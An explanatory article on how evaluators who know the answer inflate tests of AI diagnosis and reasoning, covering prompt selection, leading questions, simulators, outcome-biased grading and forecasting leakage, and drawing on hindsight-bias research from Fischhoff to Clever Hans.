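# How evaluators who know the answer inflate tests of AI diagnosis and reasoning

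## What is evaluator hindsight?

Evaluator hindsight is the influence that knowing the right answer has on how a person or program writes, asks or judges a test item. It is a particular concern in tests of large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, because the model's only information about a patient or problem is the words somebody gives it. Researchers testing whether a model can diagnose disease mostly use cases with an established diagnosis, since they could not score the answers otherwise. Whoever describes a case therefore tends to know the diagnosis, and may unintentionally word the description in a way that leads to it, without stating anything false. The score then measures the evaluator's knowledge together with the model's ability. Psychologists have long studied a related tendency, hindsight bias, which makes an outcome look more predictable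 to people who already know it.

### One patient, two prompts

Take an invented patient. A 46-year-old woman comes to a clinic with nausea and vomiting, and a nurse fills in an intake sheet with some twenty items, from her blood pressure to her recent holiday. Weeks later, blood tests show that she has Addison's disease, a rare disorder in which the adrenal glands make too little of the hormones that sustain blood pressure and keep salt in the body. Two doctors of equal training each use the intake sheet to write a prompt, the text that goes to the model. One of them writes on the day of the visit:

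> A 46-year-old woman has had nausea, vomiting and pain in the upper abdomen for three weeks. She takes ibuprofen for backache and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. She has been tired since she started a new job in the spring, and has lost 4 kg. She went on holiday in June and looks tanned. Blood pressure is 98/60 and sodium is slightly low at 131. What is the most likely diagnosis?

The other writes after the blood tests:

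> A 46-year-old woman with an underactive thyroid has had months of fatigue and weight loss. Her skin has darkened, including the creases of her palms, and she craves salt. Her blood pressure is low at 98/60, sodium is low at 131 and potassium is raised at 5.2. She has also had nausea and vomiting recently. What is the most likely diagnosis?

Both texts are true and use only facts that were on the intake sheet on the first day. The text from the day of the visit is a blind prompt, because its writer did not know the answer. The later text, written by someone who knew the answer, is an informed prompt.

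The prompts differ first in which details they include. The informed prompt includes the salt craving, the palms and the potassium, and leaves out the ibuprofen, the stomach pain, the new job and the holiday. Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach, so mentioning it makes an ulcer or gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining) look likely. A doctor who did not have Addison's disease in mind would have little reason to write down the salt craving. In *Addison's Disease Symptoms*, a South African survey of patients, only 15% had the craving at presentation, while 43% had vomiting.

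The prompts also order the facts differently. The blind prompt opens with the vomiting that brought the woman in. The informed prompt leaves it until last and opens with the thyroid, which often fails alongside the adrenal glands. The blind prompt also says she "looks tanned" and mentions a holiday, which suggests a harmless cause, while "has darkened" in the informed prompt presents the change in her skin as a symptom. Small changes in wording can change a model's diagnosis. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) describes a dementia case in which one version contained the phrase "no hallucinations" and another had the patient deny seeing phantoms or spirits. Eight of 11 models chose Pick's disease on the clinical wording, but on the patient's wording eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, a disease known for its visual hallucinations.

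Finally, suppose the model answers "gastritis" to both prompts. The doctor who does not know the diagnosis might ask what else to consider, while the doctor who does might ask whether one condition could explain the skin, the salt craving and the potassium together. The second doctor's question is a leading question because its wording suggests a particular answer. Physicians who reviewed model replies for *MedRedFlag* (2026) found that when a user built a question around an assumed diagnosis such as lymphoma, the model readily responded to that possibility without first asking about the wider symptoms.

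*Delay in Diagnosis of Addison's Disease* (Bhattacharya, Blackbourn and Yadav, 2026) describes a real patient much like the invented woman. She was 55, went home from an emergency department with a diagnosis of gastritis, and returned twice, still vomiting, before the hospital admitted her. Only after she was admitted did a thorough history and examination reveal darkened skin and salt cravings that had begun two to three months earlier, which none of the previous notes mentioned. Anyone who builds a test case from the finished chart therefore has findings that the doctors at the first visit lacked. In this respect the real case is worse than the invented one, where the facts were at least on the sheet.

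### Four roles through which the answer can enter

A test of diagnosis involves up to four roles, and one person may fill several of them. The case writer writes the case text, or vignette, that the model reads. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026) used 180 vignettes, each with a predefined expected diagnosis and all the information needed to establish it. A real intake sheet may lack some of that information. Using such complete vignettes did little harm to the paper's comparison of English with French, because both versions of a case contain the same hints, whose effects should largely cancel out in the difference. Those effects remain in the absolute scores, such as the median of 18 points out of 18 that OpenAI's o3 model reached in both languages.

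An evaluator who knows the answer can let it influence what to ask and when to ask again. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from physics. The physicist Alex Lupsasca had recently found unexpected symmetries in an equation for waves around a rotating black hole, and wanted to see whether GPT-5 Pro, which had no access to that work, could find them too. After five minutes, the model wrongly answered that there were only trivial ones. Lupsasca opened a new session, posed the much simpler equation for flat space, received a correct answer, and then repeated the original question word for word. The model produced the right symmetries in about 18 minutes. A physicist without the answer might well have tried flat space too, since physicists routinely simplify problems, but would have had less reason to reject the first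 reply and no way of knowing that the easier equation shared the hidden structure of the harder one. The paper classifies the episode as independent rediscovery, but notes that the scaffolding mattered. Each approach was run only once, so chance could also account for part of the difference.

In interactive tests, a simulator plays the patient or supplies test results. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) describes how benchmarks differ in the information they give the simulator. In AgentClinic, the language model that plays the patient receives the symptoms but not the diagnosis. In SDBench, a "gatekeeper" model receives the complete case file, including the final diagnosis, and invents plausible findings for tests that nobody ran on the real patient. The simulator in DiagGym also receives the final diagnosis. A simulator given the diagnosis could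 reveal it without naming it, for instance by making an invented result a little too typical of the disease.

A grader needs the reference diagnosis, the one that counts as correct, to mark a final diagnosis right or wrong, and this need not cause bias. The risk of bias arises when the same grader also judges the quality of the reasoning. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) gave 62 supervisors of trainee doctors six cases in which a trainee settled on one plausible diagnosis and never tested for another. Only the last paragraph, which gave the patient's outcome, varied. The average mark was 6.26 out of 10 when the patient recovered and 5.25 when the patient came to harm, on a Dutch scale where 6 is the lowest pass. This is outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by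 what the decision-maker could have known. The supervisors were marking fictional trainees, so the one-point gap may not carry over to model replies, but a grader who sees that a model reached the right diagnosis could likewise mark its reasoning too generously.

### A formal definition

Let X be the presentation-time information: what the clinic knew when the patient arrived, before anyone had established the diagnosis. Let Y be the reference diagnosis and P the prompt. The prompt is blind when P is independent of Y given X, that is, when

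p(P | X, Y) = p(P | X).

Suppose many patients have identical intake sheets and some turn out to have Addison's disease. If the writers are blind, patients with the disease get the same spread of prompts as patients without it. A doctor who suspects Addison's disease from the sheet alone, and therefore puts the skin first, has still written a blind prompt, because the suspicion came from X.

The size of the leak is the conditional mutual information

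I(P; Y | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, P),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The leak is the amount by which the prompt reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis for a reader who already has the whole intake sheet. It is zero exactly when the prompt is blind. A useful bound follows from the chain rule for mutual information:

I(P; Y) ≤ I(X; Y) + I(P; Y | X).

For a blind prompt the last term is zero, so the prompt, being a summary of the sheet, can contain no more information about the diagnosis than the sheet did. An informed prompt can contain more, but only by as much as the leak.

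In this definition, X has to include everything the writer had at the time. Suppose a doctor saw the woman's palms but the sheet omitted them. If X were only the sheet, a prompt that mentions the palms would count as leaking even though nobody yet knew the answer. This mistake is hard to avoid with old hospital records. When Zhu and colleagues found models more accurate on benchmark case texts than on arrival records, they could treat the gap only as an upper limit on hindsight, because their database held no doctor's note from the time of arrival. After the model's first reply, X also includes whatever the model has answered, and a follow-up question is blind if it depends on nothing outside X. An evaluator who writes "try again" only after wrong answers fails this condition, even though the words contain no medical information. Feedback that depends on the correct answer is called oracle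 feedback.

The formula covers the case writer and the questioner. It also covers the simulator if P includes the replies to the model's requests. It does not cover the grader, who acts after the model has answered and can change the score but not the prompt.

Hindsight inflation is the effect of a leak on a model's score. It equals the model's accuracy on informed prompts minus its accuracy on blind prompts for the same cases. If a model diagnosed 70 of 100 patients correctly from informed prompts and 55 from blind ones, the inflation would be 15 percentage points. Inflation depends on the model as well as the prompts, so a model that couldn't use the hints would show none, even if the leak were large.

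The comparison works only if both sets of writers are equally skilled. Otherwise it mixes the effect of knowing the answer with the effect of writing a better case description, which can be large. Singh and colleagues had a language model retell 1,000 exam cases in a clinician's voice and in two patients' voices, with a separate check that every original fact survived. Twelve open models averaged 63.5% correct on the clinician's version and 54.6% and 53.1% on the patients' versions, a pooled loss of 9.6 points. The patients' versions were also more than twice as long and were generated with different settings, so Singh and colleagues do not attribute the whole loss to voice. Still, a study comparing doctors who knew the diagnosis with patients who did not could find a gap of about that size even without any effect of hindsight. Medical training may also introduce a milder form of hindsight.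 In *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events*, physicians rather than patients entered the symptoms, and the researchers caution that a physician may picture a representative case while entering them.

### The arithmetic of selection

It may seem odd that a true detail, already on the intake sheet, could give anything away merely because someone chose to repeat it. The calculation is short. Consider patients whose sheets look like the invented woman's, salt craving included, and suppose that 10% of them have Addison's disease. That 10% already takes account of everything the craving itself reveals. Now suppose that writers who know the diagnosis mention the craving in 90% of write-ups when the disease is present, and in 15% when it is absent, since in the latter case it looks like a quirk of diet. (The figures are illustrative.) The mention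 is then 0.90 / 0.15 = 6 times as likely with the disease as without it, and by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds by 6:

- prior odds: 0.10 / 0.90 = 1/9
- odds after the mention: 6 × 1/9 = 2/3
- probability after the mention: (2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 40%

The writer's choice to mention the craving has by itself raised the probability from 10% to 40%. If the writer had left it out, a reader who had the sheet and noticed the omission would have lowered the probability from 10% to about 1.3%. Averaged over both possibilities, the writer's choice removes 0.17 of the original 0.47 bits of uncertainty, or more than a third. A second detail with the same mention rates would multiply the odds by 6 again and raise the probability to 80%, if writers chose the two details independently. They probably do not, since a writer with Addison's disease in mind will tend to include both, and the combined effect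 would then be smaller.

With blind writers the ratio is 1. However often they mention the craving, they do so at the same rate for patients with the same sheet whether or not the disease is there, so the probability stays at 10% for a reader who has the sheet. A reader with only the prompt can learn something even from a blind writer's choices, because those choices reflect the writer's honest suspicions. The same is true of laboratory data. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes that doctors often order tests because they suspect something, so the existence of a result is itself a clue. A model that uses such clues is not profiting from hindsight, because they come from what a doctor could judge at the time.

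A model can gain the factor of 6 only if it has learned that writers mention what matters. It has many chances to learn this from its training text, since exam questions and published case reports seldom mention an irrelevant craving. Some evidence suggests that models give weight to a detail simply because it is mentioned. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), researchers added either repeated evidence or irrelevant text to a case. Neither addition carried new diagnostic information, yet the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), models that read chest X-rays became less accurate when their input also contained old reports on unrelated matters, such as a knee X-ray, though the most advanced models lost the least accuracy. These results are consistent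 with a cruder habit of treating whatever is in the prompt as relevant, and neither shows that models apply anything like the Bayesian calculation above. That habit would help a model on the informed prompt, where everything is relevant, and hurt it on the blind one, which includes irrelevant details such as the ibuprofen and the holiday.

An informed prompt also helps more directly, without the model having to infer anything about the writer. It contains the salt craving and the potassium, which the blind prompt leaves out, so any model with ordinary medical knowledge has more to work with. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (Ling, 2026) found that models diagnosed far better from facts selected after a view of the whole case than from facts they had to request one at a time. In practice, hindsight inflation will combine the gain from this extra information with the gain from the mere fact that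 a detail was mentioned.

### How it differs from contamination and other leaks

Training-data contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Writing new cases is the usual remedy, but it does not prevent evaluator hindsight. The case of the woman with Addison's disease is newly invented, but the informed prompt still points to her diagnosis. The black-hole test had the same weakness because the questioner had access to the published result, even though the model did not.

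Evaluator hindsight also differs from a label stated outright. An editor can search a case text for the words "Addison's disease" and delete them, but deleting "her skin has darkened" would remove a real symptom. When Zhu and colleagues masked the names of diagnoses in their case texts, those texts still had an advantage over the arrival records.

Evaluator hindsight is most easily confused with a problem in forecasting research. Forecasters often backtest a model by asking it to predict, as of some past date, an event whose outcome is now public. The model may have read about the outcome in training. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, find the earliest date at which anyone could have known each claim in a model's reasoning, and count the claim as leaked if that date falls after the supposed date of the forecast. When a model is predicting a Court ruling,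 for example, "The Court ruled 6-3" is always a leak, but the fact that the Court has nine justices never is. Telling the model to ignore later events does not reliably prevent leaks. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, found frequent violations of explicit cutoff dates across four kinds of task. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (2026) reports an average leakage rate on questions of 40.0% when the cutoff gap was one day and 27.9% when it was thirty days.

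In these backtests, the model itself knows something about the outcome, even if the prompt reveals nothing. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) notes that a model can learn of a recession from ordinary news text without ever having seen the test question about it. The paper also shows that if leaked information pulls a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome, the squared error falls by a share of 1 − (1 − w)². A model pulled halfway therefore gets 75% of the error reduction it would get from memorising the answer. Leakage is hard to detect because models legitimately know more about the period just before their training ended. When Zhang and Stadie applied the standard before-and-after comparison to questions that all resolved after training, four of five leading models still looked contaminated.

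Evaluator hindsight can also enter a backtest through the person or program that writes the questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examined sets of questions that researchers had generated from news reports after the events. One question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a particular Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask that beforehand, so the question itself is a strong hint about what happened. The researchers who built that set tried to balance it by adding altered questions with the opposite outcome, but even weak classifiers exploited such shortcuts to reach more than 80% accuracy on its yes-or-no questions. A model could use these shortcuts even if its training ended years before the events.

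## How does knowing the answer change a person's judgement of a case?

Decades before anyone tested a language model, psychologists measured hindsight bias in students and physicians. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see a known outcome as having been predictable. Their experiments show how knowing the answer changes a person's judgement, even before that person writes a prompt.

### Fischhoff's experiments

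The founding experiments appear in Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 psychology paper that a health care safety journal reprinted in 2003. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. It gave about a dozen facts, including that the Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, that the mountains suited their raiding tactics, and that the British officers became cautious only after sharp reverses. The war could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement.

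One group read only the passage. Four other groups read it with an extra sentence that presented one of the four endings as true, so three of these groups received a false report. Everyone then estimated how probable each ending had been, given the passage. Readers who were told no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. For a Gurkha victory, which never happened, the average was 21.3% among readers told no ending and 38.4% among those told that the Gurkhas had won.

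Fischhoff also used a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases, for a total of 24 comparisons. In every comparison, readers who were told an ending gave it a higher probability than uninformed readers did, by between 3.6 and 23.4 percentage points and by 10.8 on average. Being told an ending roughly doubled the odds readers gave it, and the effect was greatest for endings that uninformed readers had thought improbable.

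The students also rated the relevance of each fact on a seven-point scale. These ratings matter more than the probabilities to people who write case texts, because they have to decide which facts on an intake sheet are relevant. In one group of students, the officers' late caution scored 4.28 with no report of the outcome, 5.78 after a report of British victory and 4.11 after a report of Gurkha victory. Some shifts are harder to explain. Students who believed the British had won rated the small size of the Gurkha force as less relevant than uninformed students did, although it might seem an obvious reason for a British win.

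It can be reasonable to change one's mind after learning how something ended. Fischhoff gives the example of a judge who has seen four such wars, two won by the Gurkhas, and then hears of another Gurkha victory. That judge should now think Gurkha victories more likely. Similarly, a doctor who learns that a tanned, vomiting patient had Addison's disease has learned that a tan can be a sign of it. The mistake is not noticing that one's mind has changed, and Fischhoff's other two experiments tested for that.

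In the second experiment, 80 students received the reports and were told to answer as if they did not know what had happened. Their estimates for the reported ending were still 9.2 points above those of people who did not know it. The drop from 10.8 points was too small to distinguish from chance. Students who tried to ignore a British victory also believed they would have seen the importance of the officers' caution without being told who won.

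In the third experiment, 94 students guessed how other students, who did not know the ending, had answered. Those who had been told the ending guessed that the other students had given it a probability 8.7 points higher than those who had not been told guessed. A doctor who knows the diagnosis faces much the same task when trying to write the prompt that a colleague who didn't know it would have written.

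### How large and how reliable the effect is

Later attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated it closely with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists would call medium-sized. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between informed and uninformed judgements. Their pooled effect across all comparisons was 0.12 standard deviations. FORRT's catalogue of replications, at *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists a third attempt, by Pinto in 2024, which also failed. Both failed attempts added a measure of depressive symptoms, and their results are reported in almost the same words, so they may not be independent.

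The wider literature falls between these results. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about a third of a standard deviation. The effect varied with how familiar people were with the task, and could be unusually large for almanac-style general-knowledge questions. Fischhoff's 10.8 points are therefore a poor guide to how much knowing the answer will change a particular doctor's judgement of a particular case.

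Hindsight bias also includes several distinct effects. In *I knew it all along*, von der Beck (2018) follows earlier researchers in separating a distorted memory of one's own expectations from the impressions that an event was inevitable or foreseeable. These effects can move in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people rated an outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable once they knew it, but their memory of what they had expected still shifted towards what had happened. So an evaluator who feels surprised by a diagnosis may still misremember how the case first looked.

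Warning people about the bias does little to prevent it. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review of the field, reports that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people reconstruct their earlier perspective might work. Some evidence supports this. Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, had people judge a scenario with the outcome in mind and then again as if they did not know it, and their probability estimates were lower the second time. Arkes and colleagues (1988) reduced the bias in diagnosis by asking people to give reasons why each possible diagnosis might be correct. An evaluator who knows that a patient has Addison's disease could likewise give reasons why gastritis might be correct before writing up the case, though that would be a weaker safeguard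 than not knowing the answer.

### Physicians who learn the diagnosis

Arkes and colleagues (1981) gave five groups of physicians, 75 in all, the history of a 37-year-old bartender whose left knee had become painful, hot and swollen, followed a few days later by his left wrist and right knee. The physicians assigned probabilities totaling 100% to four possible diagnoses. For four of the groups, the history opened by naming one of the four as the diagnosis, and the physicians had to judge the case as if they were making the diagnosis themselves.

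The physicians who were not told the answer gave a 44% probability to Reiter's syndrome, a joint inflammation that follows an infection elsewhere in the body, and 29% to gout. Those who were told that the answer was Reiter's syndrome, or that it was gout, showed no bias. The other two diagnoses, hepatitis and arthritis after a streptococcal infection, shared the remaining 27%. Physicians who were told that one of these was the answer gave it two to three times the probability that the uninformed group did. With only about 15 physicians per group, the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect on the likelier diagnoses, but the pattern matches Fischhoff's finding that knowing an outcome raises its judged probability most when the outcome is improbable.

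Dawson, Arkes and colleagues (1988), in *Hindsight bias*, tested physicians in a setting closer to their working lives, the clinicopathologic conference. At these hospital teaching sessions, a doctor works through a difficult case in front of colleagues, and a pathologist then announces the correct diagnosis. The researchers interrupted four conferences, attended by 160 physicians and trainees. Half the audience estimated the probability of five possible diagnoses before the announcement. The other half heard the answer first, then gave the estimates they thought they would have made without it. Of those who did not know the answer, 30% ranked the correct diagnosis first, compared with 50% of those who did. In a later account, which Collins quotes in *Hindsight*, Arkes reports that the correct diagnosis gained about 12 percentage points on average, close to Fischhoff's figure, but he refers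 to eight conferences rather than four.

Less experienced physicians showed the bias throughout, but more experienced ones showed it only on the easier cases. Arkes attributes this to senior physicians recognising the hard cases as ones they would have missed, because the disease was so rare or its presentation so abnormal. This seems to conflict with the bartender experiment, where the improbable diagnoses produced all the bias. In research that von der Beck reviews, people show no hindsight bias when they cannot make sense of what happened, which may reconcile the two results. An improbable diagnosis leaves the most room for a judgement to shift, but the shift may occur only if the physician can fit the facts to the diagnosis afterwards. Addison's disease would then be especially likely to bias a writer who knows the answer, since it is easy to overlook beforehand and explains nearly everything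 on the sheet once named.

### The curse of knowledge

Economists use the phrase "curse of knowledge" for the difficulty informed people have in imagining what it is like not to know. In the best-known demonstration, in 1990, Stanford University doctoral student Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of well-known songs on a table while a listener tried to name them. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half the songs, but listeners recognised three out of 120 (2.5%). Tappers hear the melody in their minds as they tap, so it is hard for them to imagine hearing only the knocks.

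Bernstein and colleagues found a similar result with recorded words filtered to make the consonants hard to hear. People who first heard the clear version overestimated how many of their peers could identify the muffled one, even after a warning about this error.

The same thing should happen when an informed writer rereads a prompt. To a doctor who knows that the woman has Addison's disease, the darkened palms and the salt craving look like plain facts that any competent colleague would have put first, and the doctor doesn't notice having selected them. If the model then answers correctly, the doctor will naturally conclude that it recognised a fairly clear case, and will overlook the help the prompt gave. Fischhoff's students made a similar mistake when they assumed they would have seen the importance of the officers' caution anyway. A writer's sincere belief that a prompt is neutral is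 therefore weak evidence that it is.

Informed writers may not always help the model, though. Newton's tappers knew the song and communicated it very badly. A specialist might similarly leave out a detail because the diagnosis seems obvious without it, which would make the prompt harder than one written blind. The curse of knowledge predicts that writers will misjudge how much their prompts reveal, but finding out whether this raises or lowers a model's score requires comparing actual prompts.

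Reusing the same cases could make the problem worse. *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations*, a commentary on simulation training for clinicians, argues that the more often trainers run a scenario, the harder they find it to recall their first experience of it. People who maintain test cases for AI models and have watched dozens of models attempt them are in much the same position.

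### Grading a decision by its outcome

Hindsight bias affects how predictable an outcome seems, and it often occurs together with outcome bias, which affects how good a decision seems. Baron and Hershey (1988) demonstrated outcome bias in five experiments on medical and financial decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but that killed 8% of patients. His physician decided to operate. In some versions of the case the operation succeeded, and in others the man died.

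Since the risk was 8% either way, the outcome did not show whether the physician had chosen well. Participants still rated the decision more favourably, and the physician as more competent, when the patient lived. Most of those asked agreed that the outcome should not count. The first of the five experiments had only 20 participants, each of whom saw both kinds of ending. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated it with 692 people who each saw only one ending, and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

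Expert reviewers do the same when they judge the work of their own profession. Caplan and colleagues (1991) asked 112 anaesthesiologists to judge the care in 21 cases in which a patient was injured. Each case had two versions, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of reviewers who called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

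Zwaan and colleagues (2017) asked 37 physicians to read eight diagnostic work-ups and identify which cognitive biases from a list, such as settling on a diagnosis too early, each one contained. The physicians found an average of 1.75 biases when the ending implied that the diagnosis had been correct and 3.45 when it implied an error. They also agreed with one another hardly more than chance would predict about which biases were present. This is a serious problem for grading a model's reasoning by looking for named errors, because the count seems to depend more on the known result than on the text.

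The supervisors in the experiment by van Sassen and colleagues, who gave trainees about a point less when the patient came to harm, also wrote comments that suggest how the bias operates. In one of the cases, a trainee treated shortness of breath as pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The supervisors made an average of 2.35 critical points per case after a bad outcome and 1.80 after a good one. Yet 97% of all their points, favourable and critical, concerned the trainee's process, and hardly any mentioned the outcome. The supervisors found more faults in the same reasoning after a bad outcome, but they do not seem to have consciously punished bad luck. When they scored each trainee again after writing the feedback, the gap remained.

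It would be too simple to say that the lower mark was the biased one. The trainees had overlooked the alternative diagnosis in both versions, so a good outcome may have hidden a real fault. An experiment needs a third group that learns no outcome to show which way the marks move, and Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, included one. They asked 191 Dutch physicians, mostly in emergency medicine, to rate the care in four cases. The cases ranged from excellent to poor care, and each physician learned of a good outcome, a bad outcome or none. In three of the four cases, the share of physicians who rated the care as adequate depended heavily on that information:

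| Case and standard of care | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma, below-average care | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain, poor care | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the abdominal case, nearly all the change in approval came from the bad outcome, which cut it by almost half. In the chest-pain case, it came from the good outcome, which tripled approval of care that the researchers had chosen as an example of poor practice. The chest-pain result is more worrying for tests of AI, because a grader who knows that a model reached the reference diagnosis is like a physician who knows that the patient recovered. The evidence for it is weaker, though, because the confidence intervals for the two approval rates, 8% and 24%, overlap slightly. In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the outcome made no difference, so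 very good reasoning may be fairly safe from this bias. Years of experience made no difference to the ratings.

The remedy is to judge the reasoning separately from marking the final diagnosis, since only the marking requires the reference diagnosis. To judge the reasoning, a grader needs medical knowledge and the information available when the patient presented. For example, whether a model should have considered a blood clot in a breathless patient depends on the patient's signs and risk factors that day, so a grader can decide this before seeing the reference diagnosis.

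Knowing the answer helps a grader notice real oversights. A reviewer who knows about the clot, for example, will check whether anybody tested for one. But the reviewer will also look harder at failures than at successes. Plaum and colleagues raise the same concern about hospitals, which are likely to investigate more cases with poor outcomes even when the care was similar. A model that guessed correctly would escape the scrutiny given to a model that used the same reasoning but guessed wrong.

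### From judging a case to writing one

In all the experiments on physicians described so far, participants judged cases the researchers had already written, either by estimating probabilities or by rating somebody's care. None of the physicians had to turn an intake sheet into a prompt. If knowing the answer changes which facts seem relevant to a person, it will probably also change which facts they put in the prompt. But this might not happen if the writer compensates by copying the whole sheet, or is careless enough to write much the same text with or without the answer.

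The closest evidence on writing comes from outside medicine. Von der Beck gave 176 people the same eleven short newspaper items about an invented dam in Spain and asked them to write an encyclopedia article about it, following Wikipedia's rules on neutrality and sources. Half of them also learned that the dam had collapsed. Three raters, who did not know which participants had this information, scored how strongly each article suggested that a disaster was likely, inevitable and foreseeable. On a scale from 1 to 5, the informed participants' articles averaged 2.49 and the others 1.92, a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Participants who thought a collapse more likely wrote articles that suggested a disaster more strongly, and writing in a group instead of alone did not reduce the effect.

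Von der Beck's study of a real article indicates how true statements can produce such a slant. Eight weeks after the 2011 accident, Wikipedia's page on the Fukushima nuclear plant had become highly suggestive of disaster, mainly because it now included facts that were known before the accident but missing from the earlier page, such as the risks of the reactor type. Mentioning the salt craving only after the blood tests is the same kind of selection. When 446 people from six countries each read one of the two versions, those who read the later one rated the accident 1.21 points more likely on an 11-point scale.

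These results make it plausible that knowing the diagnosis would also affect how a doctor writes up a case, but they do not show how much this would change a model's accuracy. Readers of the Fukushima page already knew about the accident, and raters of the dam articles knew they were looking for signs of a disaster. A model given a prompt about a vomiting woman has to find one diagnosis among hundreds, and a slant that raters can detect when looking for it may or may not be enough to lead the model to the right one.

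## Can a question pass its answer to whoever replies?

Von der Beck's participants slanted their articles about the dam once they knew it had collapsed. Such a slant can inflate a score only if whoever reads the text or hears the question answers differently because of it. Psychologists have studied whether this happens with a horse, laboratory rats, preschool children and adult eyewitnesses. Since 2023, several groups have also tested language models by putting someone's opinion about the answer into the prompt.

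### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher in Berlin, was showing crowds a horse named Hans that seemed to do arithmetic, read, spell, recognise musical notes and work out the weekday of a date. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. Oskar Pfungst, a psychologist, tested the horse in a tent in von Osten's courtyard and published the results in the book *Clever Hans*.

Pfungst compared trials "with knowledge", in which the questioner knew the answer, and trials "without knowledge", in which nobody present knew it. He alternated the two so that the horse's tiredness or sulking could not explain the failures. When the experimenters held up number cards that none of them could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials. When the questioner knew the number, Hans was right in 98% of 42 trials. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst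 whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans gave the right total in 3 of 31 trials. When the men repeated the sums knowing the answers, he got 29 of 31 right.

This is the same comparison as the one between informed and blind prompts, and on the number cards the hindsight inflation would be 90 percentage points. It also showed Pfungst that Hans could not read numbers, before Pfungst had any idea how the answers were reaching the horse. He worked that out later by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. At the right count von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Other questioners made the same movements without knowing it, and spectators who had not heard about them never noticed. When Hans wore large blinders, he was right in 6% of the trials in which he could not see the questioner and 89%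 of those in which he could. Popular accounts often misreport these figures as the results for questioners who did not know the answer and questioners who did.

In one series of tests, Pfungst asked Hans for the weekdays of 14 dates without knowing them himself, and Hans got four right. But the horse's keeper was standing nearby and knew the weekdays of those four. When Pfungst asked about more remote dates, which the keeper could not work out either, Hans failed. A test of a language model could have the same flaw if someone who doesn't know the diagnosis writes the prompt, but a colleague who does know it edits the prompt before anyone sends it.

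The horse Clever Hans is an imperfect precedent for a leading question, because the question didn't help him. He answered just as well when Pfungst didn't ask it, aloud or silently. All his cues came from the questioner's head movements while he was tapping. A model can't see those movements, and the closest equivalent in a chat is an evaluator who asks again after a wrong answer and stops after a right one.

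### What experimenters and interviewers expect

Von Osten knew the correct answers to his questions. Sixty years later, *The effect of experimenter bias on the performance of the albino rat* (Rosenthal and Fode, 1963) tested whether experimenters would also get the results they expected when the expectation had no basis. *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged* (Rosenthal and Jacobson, 1968) describes the experiment, in which twelve psychology students each received five rats of the same strain and had to teach them to run a maze. Six students believed their rats came from a line bred for brightness, and the other six believed theirs came from a dull line. The supposedly bright rats did better from the start. Their students also reported being friendlier to them and handling them more often and more gently.

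A second rat experiment gave the same result. In *On the Social Psychology of the Psychological Experiment* (1963), Rosenthal recalls that when the researchers told one group of students the truth, those with "dull" rats found it interesting that the others had fallen for the trick, but insisted that their own rats really were dull.

Gentle handling may help a rat, but a typed prompt has no equivalent. Rosenthal's experiments with photographs are somewhat closer to prompting an AI, because the subjects were people answering a question. Experimenters read out identical instructions and asked people to rate faces from −10, for someone who had just failed badly, to +10, for someone who had just succeeded. Some experimenters expected an average of about +5 and others about −5. Rosenthal ran three such experiments, with a total of 30 experimenters and about 375 raters. In each experiment, every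 experimenter who expected high ratings obtained a higher average than any who expected low ones. Since the wording was fixed, the expectation must have reached the raters through tone or expression, or affected how the experimenters wrote down the ratings. Neither route is open to someone typing a prompt, who can convey an expectation only through the choice of words.

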